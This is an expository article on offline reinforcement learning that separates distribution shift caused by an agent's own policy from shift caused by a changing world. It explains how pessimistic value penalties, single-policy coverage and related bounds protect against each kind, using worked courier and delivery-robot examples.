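# Distribution shift an agent causes, distribution shift it does not, and how far pessimistic methods protect against each

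## What is distribution shift, and which part of it does an agent cause?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use. For example, a program that learned to recognise skin cancer from one hospital's photographs may do worse at another hospital, where the cameras and patients differ. The program did not cause that difference. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program (the *agent*) learns from rewards to make a series of decisions, and each decision affects what it observes next. An agent that decides differently from whoever produced its training data will therefore end up in different situations even if the world has not changed, though often it has. Researchers call both kinds of difference "distribution shift", but a method that deals with one may not help with the other.

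### The basic concepts

The usual mathematical model of such a problem is the *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, a distribution of starting states, a reward for each action in each state, and *dynamics*, which give the probability of each possible next state after the agent takes a given action in a given state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history. For a courier delivering parcels in a town, the state is the courier's position, the time and the parcels still in the van. An action is the choice of the next road, the dynamics depend on the traffic, and the reward is the fee for each parcel that arrives on time.

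A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, such as "take the bridge before four o'clock and the ring road after". To compare policies, we need a single number for a whole stream of rewards, so we weight each reward by its delay. Every step of delay multiplies a reward by the *discount factor* γ, which lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a fee three steps away counts for 0.73 of a fee now. The *value* of a state under a policy is the sum of discounted rewards the agent can expect from that state onwards if it follows the policy. The value of an action in a state, often written Q(s, a), is the same sum if the agent takes that action now and follows the policy afterwards.

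In *offline reinforcement learning*, the learner gets a fixed set of recorded steps, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and cannot try out actions while it learns. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives medicine as an example. Nobody would let a half-trained policy treat patients, but hospitals have records of treatments that physicians chose. The rule that produced the recorded actions is called the *behaviour policy*. It need not be written down, and the learner often does not know it. For the courier firm, it is whatever habits produced the drivers' logs.

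How often a policy brings the agent to each situation and action is its *occupancy*:

d(π, W)(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Here π is the policy, W is the world (its starting states and dynamics), and the sum runs over time steps t = 0, 1, 2, …, with later visits counting for less. The factor 1 − γ makes the occupancies of all state-action pairs add up to one. A policy's expected discounted reward is then its average reward under d, divided by 1 − γ. The occupancy d depends on both π and W, just as the same driving habits produce different patterns of journeys in different towns.

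The *support* of a dataset is the set of situations and actions it contains. If no driver in the logs crossed the bridge after dark, doing so is outside the support. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) defines support state by state, as the actions whose frequency in the data exceeds a small threshold, so a state missing from the data has empty support. *Coverage* is a matter of degree and is always relative to a policy. Logs full of ring-road trips cover a ring-road policy well and a bridge policy badly.

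### Splitting the shift in two

Let β be the behaviour policy and W the world that produced the data, also known as the *nominal environment*. Let π be the learned policy and W′ the world in which it goes to work. The data follow d(β, W), the deployed agent's experience follows d(π, W′), and the total shift is the difference between them. Adding and subtracting d(π, W), the occupancy that the new policy would have had in the old world, splits the total exactly:

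d(π, W′) − d(β, W) = [d(π, W) − d(β, W)] + [d(π, W′) − d(π, W)]

The bracket with two policies and one world is the *agent-induced shift*. The bracket with one policy and two worlds is the *exogenous shift*.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose each delivery involves one choice, bridge or ring road. In the old world a parcel arrives on time in 90% of trips over the bridge and 60% of trips by the ring road. The drivers in the logs use the bridge for one trip in ten. A learner can find out from the logs that the bridge is better, and its policy uses the bridge for nine trips in ten. Then roadworks begin, and only 20% of bridge trips arrive on time. The share of parcels on time is:

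| Policy | Old world | Roadworks on the bridge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logged drivers (bridge 10% of the time) | 63% | 56% |
| New policy (bridge 90% of the time) | 87% | 24% |

The firm sees punctuality fall 39 points, from 63% in its logs to 24% after deployment. According to the formula, the agent's new behaviour raised punctuality by 24 points (63 to 87) and the roadworks lowered it by 63 (87 to 24).

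If the world changes first and the policy second, the roadworks lower the logged drivers' punctuality by 7 points (63 to 56), and the switch to the new policy lowers it by another 32 (56 to 24). The total loss is the same as before, but the agent's contribution is now a loss instead of a gain, and the world's is a ninth as large. This happens because the new policy uses the bridge much more, and the bridge is what changed. Each contribution differs by 56 points between the two orders, which is the extra use of the bridge (80 points) multiplied by the drop in the bridge's punctuality (70 points). If the policy had kept the drivers' habits, or the bridge had stayed open, this product would be zero and the order would not matter.

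If the logged drivers had never used the bridge, the world-first order would give an exogenous shift of exactly zero, because roadworks there would not change any of their trips. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) includes the same condition in its definition of shift, under which a change in the environment alters the distribution of experience only if it affects situations that actually occur.

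The definitions of agent-induced and exogenous shift given here change the policy first and the environment second, for two reasons. First, the agent-induced part then concerns only the nominal environment, where the data were collected, so the data can provide evidence about it. Pessimistic methods also target this part when they subtract a penalty from the estimated value of poorly recorded actions. Second, the exogenous part then measures how the changed world affects the policy that is deployed, rather than the drivers it replaces. *OMPO* (Luo, Ji and colleagues, 2024) uses the same order for agents that keep collecting experience while they learn. It compares the new policy with the old policy under the old dynamics, then the new dynamics with the old dynamics under the new policy.

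The drawback is that nobody observes the middle term d(π, W), because the learned policy never ran in the old world. Luo and colleagues say this unknown distribution is one of the main difficulties of their method, and they rewrite the optimisation problem to avoid estimating it.

One could also average over the two orders, as game theorists do with the Shapley value, which divides a joint gain among several players. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) applies it to the changed mechanisms in a causal model, and *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) to the loss of a model's performance between two datasets. For the courier firm, the average would attribute 4 points of the loss to the policy and 35 to the roadworks. These shares add up to the total loss and favour neither order. But the policy's 4-point loss is the mean of a 24-point gain in one world and a 32-point loss in the other, so it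 doesn't match the policy's effect in either. One of those two figures also depends on how the old drivers would have fared during the roadworks, which the logs don't record.

The order in which the policy and dynamics changes are counted does not matter for the probability of a single trajectory, if the changes are measured as ratios. *SAMBO-RL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2024) writes the ratio between a trajectory's probability in the training data and its probability under the learned policy in the real environment as the product of a dynamics factor and a policy factor. In the courier example, taking the inverse ratio (deployment over logged), punctual trips over the bridge rose from 9% of logged trips to 18% of trips after deployment. That doubling is the product of a ninefold increase in use of the bridge and a fall in its punctuality to two ninths of its earlier level. Totals over many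 trajectories, including the on-time share, occupancies and values, do not factor this cleanly.

Estimation error is a further gap that belongs to neither category. The "model bias" in *SAMBO-RL* is the error of a learned model of the environment, and it can be large even when the environment has not changed. *DARA* (2022) uses "dynamics shift" broadly enough that any finite dataset from a stochastic environment has some. Estimation error shrinks as data from the nominal environment accumulate, but exogenous shift does not. Another year of logs from before the roadworks would give a very precise estimate of the old bridge's punctuality and no information about the new one's.

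### What can change outside the agent

Wibowo and colleagues break one step of interaction into the mechanisms that generate it, and most items in the following list correspond to one of these mechanisms.

- Starting states, or the population from which they come. The courier firm wins a contract in a suburb, and every day now begins there. A hospital that used to treat mostly young adults begins to admit more elderly patients.
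- Dynamics. The same action in the same state leads somewhere else, as with the roadworks.
- Observations. The streets are the same but the satnav places the van one block too far north.
- Rewards. The firm stops paying for punctuality and pays a flat fee per parcel.
- Other agents. A rival firm's vans start to fill the loading bays. Seen from one courier's seat this is a change in dynamics; in a model that represents both firms it is a change in the rival's policy.

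Wibowo and colleagues also count the way a policy runs on its hardware as a source of shift. Rounding a policy's numbers to fit a smaller chip can change the actions it selects, even though the learned rule is nominally the same. This shift counts as exogenous here because the learner did not choose it.

These changes affect occupancy differently. A new reward scheme alone leaves d(π, W) unchanged, because the van drives the same roads and earns a different sum, so the reward has to be compared separately. A faulty satnav does not change the town, but the policy picks its actions from the satnav's output, so the van ends up in different streets. The cause of this shift is exogenous, even though an onlooker would see a courier behaving oddly.

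Variation also doesn't count as distribution shift if the rule that generates it stays the same. Wibowo and colleagues describe obstacles that move one cell at every step under a fixed rule. The scene differs from moment to moment, but a shift occurs only if the rule changes, for example if the obstacles start moving randomly. Similarly, rush hour is not a shift for a courier whose logs include rush hours.

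Some changes are invisible to the agent at first. Wibowo and colleagues imagine an agent that begins 70% of its episodes on the left-hand side of a scene, with a camera that reports the side correctly. Later, only 30% of episodes begin there, and the camera swaps left and right, so the agent still sees "left" 70% of the time. Two mechanisms have changed, but the agent cannot tell until it moves and the picture moves the wrong way.

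The kind of change matters a good deal in practice. Wibowo and colleagues tabulate results from Robust-Gymnasium, a benchmark that disturbs different parts of the interaction. A simulated running robot trained without noise using PPO, a standard algorithm, scored 5,751. Random noise on its observations cut the score to 901, while noise with the same standard deviation on its actions cut it to 3,790. The same standard deviation need not mean the same severity, so this does not prove that disturbing observations does more harm in general.

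Their comparison of two methods that learn from camera images, PIE-G and SGQN, is more telling because the ranking reverses with the type of visual change. On simulated manipulation tasks with strongly altered colours, PIE-G lost about 30% of its training performance and SGQN about 64%. With a strongly altered camera view, PIE-G lost about 81% and SGQN about 43%. These percentages are approximate because the training scores come from published curves. None of these three methods is a pessimistic offline learner, but the results are reason enough to check which change was tested whenever a method is claimed to be robust.

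One kind of change does not fit the two-part split well. If rival firms reroute their vans in response to the new courier policy, then W′ depends on π. This is *performative shift*, and it would count as exogenous under the formula even though the agent caused it.

### Who separates the two

Levine and colleagues attribute distribution shift almost entirely to the policy. They name two causes, neither of which requires the world to change. The new policy visits different states, and maximising expected return leads the learner to actions for which its estimates may be wrong. They illustrate the harm with a result on imitation, in which the learner has the correct action for every recorded state. Suppose it errs with probability ε on states like those in the data, and each episode lasts H steps. The best possible bound on its expected mistakes then grows with H²ε. If it could collect correct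 labels on the states it reaches, the bound would grow only with Hε. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 10 mistakes against 0.1, leaving constants aside. One early mistake can lead to states that the data lack, where the error rate no longer holds, and the agent may go on making mistakes until the episode ends.

The other half of the split comes from work on *robust* reinforcement learning, which seeks a policy that still performs when the environment differs from the one expected. Shi and Chi (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*, describe recorded data as the product of "some behavior policy in an outdated environment", a phrase that includes both causes. They argue that many real systems change over time, so data from an earlier period is a poor guide to the present. They index occupancy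 by both the policy and the dynamics, and judge a dataset by comparing the behaviour policy's occupancy in the nominal environment with the best robust policy's occupancy in each changed environment they want to withstand. If they allow for no changed environments, only the mismatch between policies remains, and the measure reduces to one from ordinary offline learning.

*Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Blanchet, Lu and colleagues, 2023) identifies the two sources of distribution shift as a mismatch between the behaviour policy and target policies, and a mismatch between the nominal and perturbed environments. It also points out that earlier offline methods implicitly require the data to come from the real environment. That requirement fails in robotics when the data come from a simulator but the robot has to work in a real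 room. The paper's remedy, double pessimism, is to be cautious about both sources at once.

Work on transferring data between environments makes the same distinction. *Composite Flow Matching for Reinforcement Learning with Shifted-Dynamics Data* (2025) starts from a bound on the difference in return between two environments, with one term for the distance between the learned and behaviour policies and another for the change in dynamics. Methods usually reduce the policy term by imitating the behaviour policy, and the dynamics term by discarding recorded steps that no longer match the new environment. Choosing which steps to discard requires some experience of the new environment, which a purely offline learner doesn't have.

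Ni and colleagues distinguish missing coverage from changed test conditions. Missing coverage leaves parts of the environment unidentified, and it does harm "even when the deployment environment is unchanged", because the policy can reach states that the data barely contain. Test conditions change when the dynamics, rewards or task shift after the recording ended, so that an action that was best in the data is no longer best. To address both problems, they propose policies that keep adapting after deployment.

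Terminology is still unsettled. Wibowo and colleagues deny that the gap between a dataset and a learned policy is a distributional shift, because every mechanism that generates experience stays the same and only the policy has learned something. Levine and colleagues use the term in nearly the opposite way, treating this gap as the fundamental challenge that distributional shift poses.

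## How does penalising unfamiliar actions protect an agent from its own choices?

The gap between recorded data and a learned policy causes harm through errors in the estimated values of actions. The learner estimates each value from a limited number of records, so every estimate contains some error. It then chooses the action with the highest estimate, which may be highest because the action is good or because the error is large and positive. Errors tend to be largest where records are fewest, so the choice leans towards actions that the data barely contain.

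### Why the highest estimate misleads

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example using a *multi-armed bandit*, a problem with one state and one choice. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. Each of the others gives a reward of 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.25. Most of the records are of the good action, and each of the others appears perhaps once. A worse action with a single record has a one-in-four chance of an estimate of 1, which is higher than the good action's 0.5. With ten such actions, each recorded once, the chance that at least one has an estimate of 1 is 94%.

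Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for any dataset size of at least 500 records, there is a bandit problem in which choosing the action with the highest estimated reward loses almost 0.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. This happens even though the best action makes up at least 90% of the data distribution.

A learner picks its policy using the same data that contain the errors in its value estimates, so it tends to pick actions whose errors are positive. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) call this *spurious correlation* in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*. In a bandit, the errors in the estimated value of a policy fixed before seeing any data would average out to zero. But the highest estimate among the actions will on average be above zero even if every action is truly worth nothing, and one action with a single record can raise it a lot.

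Overestimation is a worse problem when decisions come in sequence, because the estimated value of an action includes the value of the next state, which the learner takes to be the highest estimate available there. One overestimate late in a sequence therefore raises the estimates of all the earlier actions that lead to it. An agent that could experiment would discover the error by trying the overrated action, but an offline learner discovers it only after deployment.

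### Subtracting a penalty

The remedy is to subtract from each estimate an amount that grows as the records thin out, and to compare what is left. This amount is the *pessimism penalty*. For a bandit with rewards between 0 and 1, Rashidinejad and colleagues use

b(a) = √( log(2A/δ) / (2n) )

where A is the number of actions, n is the number of records of action a, and δ is the probability of error that the designer accepts. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n samples is likely to stray from the true mean. With probability at least 1 − δ, every recorded action's true value lies within b of its estimate. The estimate minus the penalty is then a *lower confidence bound*, a figure that the true value very probably exceeds. An action with no records gets an estimate of 0 and a penalty of 1.

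Suppose a delivery robot can take one of two routes, and the designer accepts a 10% probability of error. The penalty is then 1.36/√n.

| Route | Recorded trips | Success in the records | Penalty | Score | True success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 900 | 80% | 0.045 | 0.755 | 80% |
| B | 4 | 100% | 0.68 | 0.32 | 50% |

With the penalty, the robot takes route A and delivers 80% of its parcels, instead of taking route B and delivering half. B's perfect record was luck, since a route that works half the time has a one in sixteen chance of succeeding four times in a row.

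The penalty depends only on how much data there is about a route. If B's true success rate were 95%, four successes in four trips would be the most likely record, but the penalty would still send the robot along A, lowering its success rate by 15 percentage points. B would need 31 trips without a failure to overtake A, and the robot won't make them because it takes A.

### The guarantee

Jin and colleagues extend the idea to sequences of decisions with an algorithm called pessimistic value iteration, which starts at the last step of an episode and works backwards. At each step it estimates, for every state and action, the immediate reward plus the value of the next state. It then subtracts a penalty Γ, which must be large enough that, with high probability, every estimate lies within Γ of the correct figure. In each state it picks the action with the highest result, and that result becomes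 the state's value in the calculation for the step before. A penalty at a late step therefore lowers the scores of the earlier actions that lead there. If a turning that appears often in the logs takes the robot into a yard that they barely contain, the turning loses value too.

Their theorem bounds the loss, meaning the difference in expected total reward between the best possible policy π* and the learned policy π̂ from a starting state x:

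V*(x) − V^π̂(x) ≤ 2 · Σₕ E*[ Γₕ(sₕ, aₕ) ]

The sum runs over the steps h of the episode, and E* is the average over the paths the best policy takes. So the loss is at most twice the expected penalty along the best policy's path. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the same bound for discounted rewards, with the penalty at step t multiplied by γᵗ.

For a single decision, the true value of the chosen action is at least its score, because scores are lower bounds. Its score is at least the best action's score, because the learner chooses the action with the highest score. The best action's score is at most two penalties below its true value, because the estimate can be one penalty too low and the learner subtracts another. The loss is therefore at most twice the best action's penalty. For the robot, if A is the best route, that is 2 × 0.045, or 0.09.

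That figure does not include route B's penalty. Adding dozens of badly recorded routes to the logs would raise the bound only slightly, because it depends on the number of actions only through the logarithm. If B were the best route, though, the bound would be 2 × 0.68 = 1.36, which is more than the robot could lose, so the theorem would guarantee nothing.

To see what the penalty removes, Jin and colleagues split the loss of any such learner into three terms that add up exactly. Spurious correlation is the amount by which the learner overestimates actions along its own path. *Intrinsic uncertainty* is the amount by which it underestimates actions along the best policy's path. *Optimisation error* is the difference between the estimates of the best policy's actions and those of the learner's own actions, and it is never positive if the learner always takes the action with the highest estimate.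 For the robot, the terms are:

| Term | No penalty (robot takes B) | Penalty (robot takes A) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spurious correlation | +0.50 | −0.045 |
| Intrinsic uncertainty | 0 | +0.045 |
| Optimisation error | −0.20 | 0 |
| Total loss | 0.30 | 0 |

The penalty removes spurious correlation because it turns the scores into lower bounds, leaving no overestimates for the agent to pick. It also increases the underestimates along the best policy's path, but these do little harm if the data cover that path well. No method can eliminate intrinsic uncertainty. For linear decision processes, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a known set of features, Jin and colleagues prove that their algorithm's loss is the smallest achievable, up to factors that depend on the number of features and the length of the episode.

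### The compliance assumption

The theorem's one assumption about the data is that it came from the environment in which the policy is judged. Jin and colleagues call this *compliance*. More exactly, given the recorded state and action, the reward and next state must follow that environment's probabilities, and earlier records may influence them only through the current state and action.

Jin and colleagues describe this assumption as minimal. It lets the people or programs that collected the data choose actions in any way, even if they changed their habits halfway through or tried to mislead the learner. The data need not cover the environment well, because the penalty accounts for thin coverage. But compliance requires the environment itself to stay the same. The true values, penalties and best policy in the theorem all refer to the nominal environment, so the theorem bounds the harm from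 agent-induced shift but not from exogenous shift.

Data can also fail to comply without anyone noticing. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that records pooled from several environments, without labels to tell them apart, comply with an average environment. This average weights each original environment in proportion to how often its records contain the action in question. In the paper's example, there are two environments and three actions, and the data collectors mostly took an action that gave a high reward in their own environment. In the average environment, two of the actions always give a reward of 1 and the third gives 0, so a learner avoids the third. Across the two real environments, the learner's policy gets an average reward of 0, while the action it avoids would have got 0.5. More records of the same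 kind would make the learner more confident in the wrong choice.

### Why records of good behaviour suffice

The theorem's bound depends on penalties along only one path, so it requires much less data coverage than older theory of offline learning, which often assumed that the data cover everything any policy might do. Records of human driving or medical treatment fall far short of that assumption because people avoid actions they believe to be bad.

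Rashidinejad and colleagues measure this weaker requirement, *single-policy coverage*, with a number, C*. It is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of the best policy's occupancy to the share of the data on that state and action. C* is 1 if the best policy produced the data, and infinite if the best policy does something that never appears in the data. For the robot, C* is 904/900, or about 1.004, if A is the best route, and 904/4, or 226, if B is. In a bandit, the penalised learner's loss shrinks in proportion to √(C*/N), ignoring logarithmic factors, where N is the total number of records.

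Rashidinejad and colleagues also show that the penalised learner does almost as well as any single action that the data cover. If the best route is missing from the logs, the learner is still guaranteed to do almost as well as the best of the well-recorded routes.

*Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for the general problem, a penalised learner needs about S·C*/((1 − γ)³ε²) records to come within ε of the best policy's value, where S is the number of states. It also proves that no method can need fewer, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. An earlier guarantee from Rashidinejad and colleagues had (1 − γ)⁵ in place of (1 − γ)³, which at γ = 0.9 means 100 times as much data.

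The learner can need far fewer records than there are transition probabilities in the environment. An environment with 1,000 states and 10 actions has 10 million of these probabilities, and most of the learner's estimates of them may be badly wrong. Li, Shi and colleagues explain that this matters little when the behaviour policy resembles the best policy. The poorly recorded actions are then mostly ones the best policy would not take, so the learner can neglect them.

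### How large the penalty should be, and what form it takes

The size of the penalty determines how much the learner relies on the rewards in the data and how much it just repeats the actions recorded there. In the robot example, the constant was 1.36, but any value above about 0.43 would make the robot choose A. If A had succeeded only half the time and B had succeeded on all of its 400 trips, a constant above 30 would still make the robot choose A. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the method becomes "take the most frequently recorded action" as the constant grows, and reverts to "take the highest estimate" as the constant shrinks to zero.

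Copying the most frequent action works well when the best action makes up more than half of a bandit's records. Its expected loss then falls exponentially as data accumulate, much faster than the guaranteed bound on the penalised learner's loss. When the best action is in the minority, copying can fail completely. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that no single setting of the penalty achieves the best rate in both cases. In one-step problems with two or more states, however, they show that the penalised learner matches the best achievable rate, up to logarithmic factors, without knowing how good the data are.

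The formula 1.36/√n needs a count for every action in every state, but a robot with a camera hardly ever sees the same image twice. Practical methods therefore penalise unfamiliarity in other ways. During training, conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the estimated values of actions that the data lack. MOPO learns a model of the environment from the data, trains the policy in that model, and subtracts from each simulated reward an amount that grows with the model's uncertainty. MOReL also trains the policy in a learned model, but whenever a simulated step leaves the familiar region, the run moves to an artificial halt state with a poor reward. Other methods keep the learned policy close to the behaviour policy, so that it seldom takes an unrecorded action.

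Staying close to the behaviour policy is a cruder protection than a count-based penalty. If 1,000 of the 10,000 trips in the courier firm's logs went over the bridge, that is plenty of evidence, and the count-based penalty on the bridge is only 0.043. A method that ties the new policy to the drivers' habits would still discourage it from using the bridge, because the drivers seldom took it. Jin and colleagues' theorem doesn't require the learned policy to resemble the behaviour policy.

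Penalising every state and action is also stricter than necessary, because comparing two policies requires only their values at the starting state. The slides *OPO RL Theory seminar* contrast this with *Bellman-consistent pessimism*, which requires only that the estimated value at the starting state be below the true value.

### The survival instinct

A penalty on unfamiliar actions can also produce sensible behaviour when the rewards in the data are wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) took standard benchmark datasets and replaced the recorded rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 agents on these datasets with five offline algorithms. One task was to make a simulated one-legged robot, the hopper, move forward as fast as possible without falling.

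Hopper policies trained on wrong rewards with ATAC, a provably pessimistic algorithm, often did much better than the policy that had collected the data, and in some cases beat policies trained on the true rewards. They also kept the hopper upright for longer, even though the reversed rewards penalised staying up.

The first of two parts of the explanation is the penalty. The hopper's recordings end when it falls, so the data contain nothing about what happens afterwards, and a pessimistic learner gives that unknown future a very low value. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.99. The worst possible future is then worth −100. A hopper that stays up and collects a reversed reward of −0.5 at every step has a future worth −50, so the learner prefers staying up despite the negative rewards.

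Li, Misra and colleagues call this the *survival instinct*. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves the problem of maximising the recorded reward, right or wrong, while staying within the support of the data for the whole episode. Their proof covers several algorithms, including MOPO and MOReL. Copying recorded actions doesn't have the same effect, because a recorded action can lead to a state where the data ends. In a small grid world with a key to reach and lava to avoid, Jin and colleagues' algorithm reached the key with all three kinds of wrong reward, and a policy that copied the data failed.

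The data are the second part of the explanation. Staying within the records leads to good behaviour only if the longest records are also the good ones, or if the records contain only good behaviour. In one hopper dataset, a record's score was almost proportional to its length. The half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, has no such pattern because all its records last 1,000 steps. In most cases, half-cheetah agents trained with wrong rewards performed at best about as well as agents that copied the data. On data that mixed many behaviour policies, agents with wrong rewards generally did worse than agents with true ones, because there were many ways to stay within the data and only the reward distinguished them. Collecting more varied data can therefore hurt performance when the rewards are unreliable.

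The algorithm matters as well. When trained with wrong rewards on data from a simulated two-legged walker, CQL almost always failed, except when a near-optimal policy had produced the data. The finding therefore holds for particular combinations of method and data rather than for every offline learner.

Penalising unfamiliar actions has a practical use in safety. Li, Misra and colleagues deleted every unsafe step from a set of benchmark datasets and trained agents on the remainder with two ordinary pessimistic algorithms. The agents performed comparably to the best specialised safe-learning method for each task and mostly took few unsafe steps, except on tasks that involve moving in circles. The researchers call these results preliminary. On their project page, *Survival Instinct in Offline RL*, they recommend the approach where collecting unsafe data would be expensive, infeasible or unethical.

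The finding also casts doubt on some benchmark scores. If an agent can do well on a dataset without any useful reward, a high score there is weak evidence that its algorithm makes good use of rewards. Li, Misra and colleagues suggest training each algorithm on wrong rewards as a control. They estimate a dataset's bias by dividing the best achievable return by the gap between that return and the lowest return among the controls. With a best return of 100, the bias is 5 if the worst control earns 80 and 2 if it earns 50.

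Two later papers, *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), on learning rewards from preferences, and *OASIS* (2024), on safe offline learning, cite the study. These are the two areas where its result matters most. The control is especially relevant to learning rewards from preferences, because a reward-learning method gets undeserved credit on any dataset where the reward hardly matters.

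Li, Misra and colleagues also warn that the bias can work against the user's intention, in which case even the right reward would not produce the right behaviour. Suppose a delivery robot's logs stop as soon as it hands over a parcel, with no mark to show that the trip ended well. The longest recordings are then of robots that wandered and never delivered anything. A pessimistic learner cannot tell a successful delivery from a fall, because both cut the recording short.

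## What is left of that protection when the world changes?

The survey *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes pessimism as "staying within the current data distribution". An agent's policy only partly determines whether it stays there, because the situations it encounters also depend on the world. An agent that copied the logged drivers exactly would still leave the data distribution if the roads had changed. A changed world also violates compliance, an assumption of Jin and colleagues' theorem. How much protection remains depends on whether the change only alters how often familiar situations come up, alters what familiar actions lead to, or puts the agent in a situation where the data contain none of the available actions.

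### Familiar situations in a new mix

Suppose 5% of a delivery robot's recorded trips were on wet floors. Its learned policy matches the best possible policy on dry floors, but its expected reward is 0.40 below the best possible on wet floors, where it had fewer records to learn from. Its average loss is therefore 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02. If the cleaners then change their schedule so that 60% of trips are on wet floors, the average loss rises to 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, 12 times as large.

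The robot's decisions are no worse than before. The value of an action in a given state depends on what follows from that state, not on how often trips begin there. So the best action on a wet floor is the same as it was, and the robot falls short of it by the same amount. Jin and colleagues' bound holds for each starting state separately, so it still holds when some starting states become more or less common, and only the average over starting states changes.

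There is a limit to how far it can move. Let L(x) be the loss from starting situation x, and let ρ(x) and ρ′(x) be the old and new frequencies of that situation. Then

Σₓ ρ′(x) · L(x) ≤ maxₓ [ρ′(x)/ρ(x)] · Σₓ ρ(x) · L(x)

The new average loss is at most the old one multiplied by the largest ratio of any situation's new frequency to its old one. This holds because loss relative to the best policy is never negative, so replacing each situation's ratio with the largest one can't lower the total. For the robot, the ratio is 12 on wet floors and 0.42 on dry ones, and the average loss grows by the full factor of 12 because all of the loss is on wet floors. If the robot had lost 0.02 on every floor, the average would have stayed at 0.02.

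Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measure how errors transfer between distributions by comparing how badly the candidate value functions fit under each one. Differences in frequency that don't affect the fit therefore don't count. Their measure is never larger than the largest frequency ratio, which they call a classical notion of error transfer, and can be much smaller.

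A new mix of situations is dangerous because losses tend to be concentrated in rare ones. Learners that model the environment usually fit the model for average accuracy over the records. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, point out that such a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on a single crucial transition.

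More records from before the change help in this case. With the penalty from the two-route example, about fifty wet-floor trips along the best route guarantee a loss of at most about 0.40 on wet floors. Five thousand such trips guarantee a loss of at most about 0.04, so the average loss in the new mix is at most about 0.024. But the robot needs more records for the new mix than for the old one. If the best policy had produced the logs, the coverage number C* would be 1 for the old mix and 12 for the new one. Li, Shi and colleagues showed that the number of records needed for a given accuracy is proportional to C*, so the robot would need 12 times as many.

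A designer who expects the new mix of states can check for this before deployment. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the goal of offline learning for a given distribution of test states, which can differ from the distribution in the logs.

All of this supposes that the robot can tell a wet floor from a dry one. Imagine another robot that can take a ramp, which works 90% of the time when dry and 10% when wet, or a corridor, which works 70% of the time in either condition. The share of successful trips is:

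| Share of wet floors | Always ramp | Always corridor | Ramp when dry, corridor when wet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 86% | 70% | 89% |
| 60% | 42% | 70% | 78% |

With a moisture sensor, the robot can learn the policy in the last column, which is best for either mix. Without a sensor, it learns to take the ramp because 86% beats 70%, and after the change it succeeds 42% of the time. As far as the robot can observe, taking the ramp is still the same action in the same state, but it now succeeds less often. A hospital that starts to admit older patients has the same problem if its records leave out age.

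### Familiar actions with different results

When recorded actions lead to new outcomes, the effect on a policy has an exact formula. Suppose a policy π runs in the nominal environment W and in a changed world W′ with the same rewards and starting states. Let P(s′ | s, a) and P′(s′ | s, a) be the probabilities of next state s′ in W and W′, and let V(s) and V′(s) be the corresponding values of state s under π.

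In either world, the value of a state is the expected reward now plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Subtracting one value from the other removes the rewards, which are the same. The difference that remains mixes two effects, because the next states have new probabilities and each of them may also have a new value. To separate the effects, add and subtract the old value of the next state, averaged with the new probabilities:

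V′(s) − V(s) = γ · E[Δ(s, a)] + γ · E′[V′(s′) − V(s′)]

Δ(s, a) = Σₛ′ [P′(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)] · V(s′)

E averages over the actions that π takes in s, and E′ averages over those actions and the next states they lead to in the changed world. Δ is the change in the expected value of the next state, with each next state still at its old value. The last term is the difference we started with, one step later. Substituting the formula into itself again and again turns the total into a sum of Δ's along the path that π takes through the changed world, where the Δ at step t has weight γᵗ⁺¹. Written with occupancies, and with v(π, W) for the policy's expected value over the starting states, this is

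v(π, W′) − v(π, W) = γ/(1 − γ) · Σₛ,ₐ d(π, W′)(s, a) · Δ(s, a)

Dann and colleagues prove this identity to compare a simulator with reality, but it holds for any two worlds with the same rewards. Because the weights are the policy's occupancy, a change in a place the policy never visits has no effect on its value. An offline learner can estimate the identity's P and V from the logs, but not P′ or d(π, W′), which belong to a world the logs do not cover.

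If we know only the size of the change, the identity still gives a bound. *Total variation* measures the difference between two probability distributions as the largest amount by which they disagree about the probability of any event. If the robot used to reach the intended junction 95 times in 100, and now reaches it 90 times and otherwise ends up in the same wrong place as before, the total variation is 0.05. When values lie between 0 and Vmax, an expected value can change by at most Vmax times the total variation, so

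|v(π, W′) − v(π, W)| ≤ γ/(1 − γ) · Vmax · TV

where TV is the total variation, averaged over the states and actions that π visits in the changed world. With γ = 0.9, a maximum value of 10 and a change of 0.05, the bound is 9 × 10 × 0.05 = 4.5.

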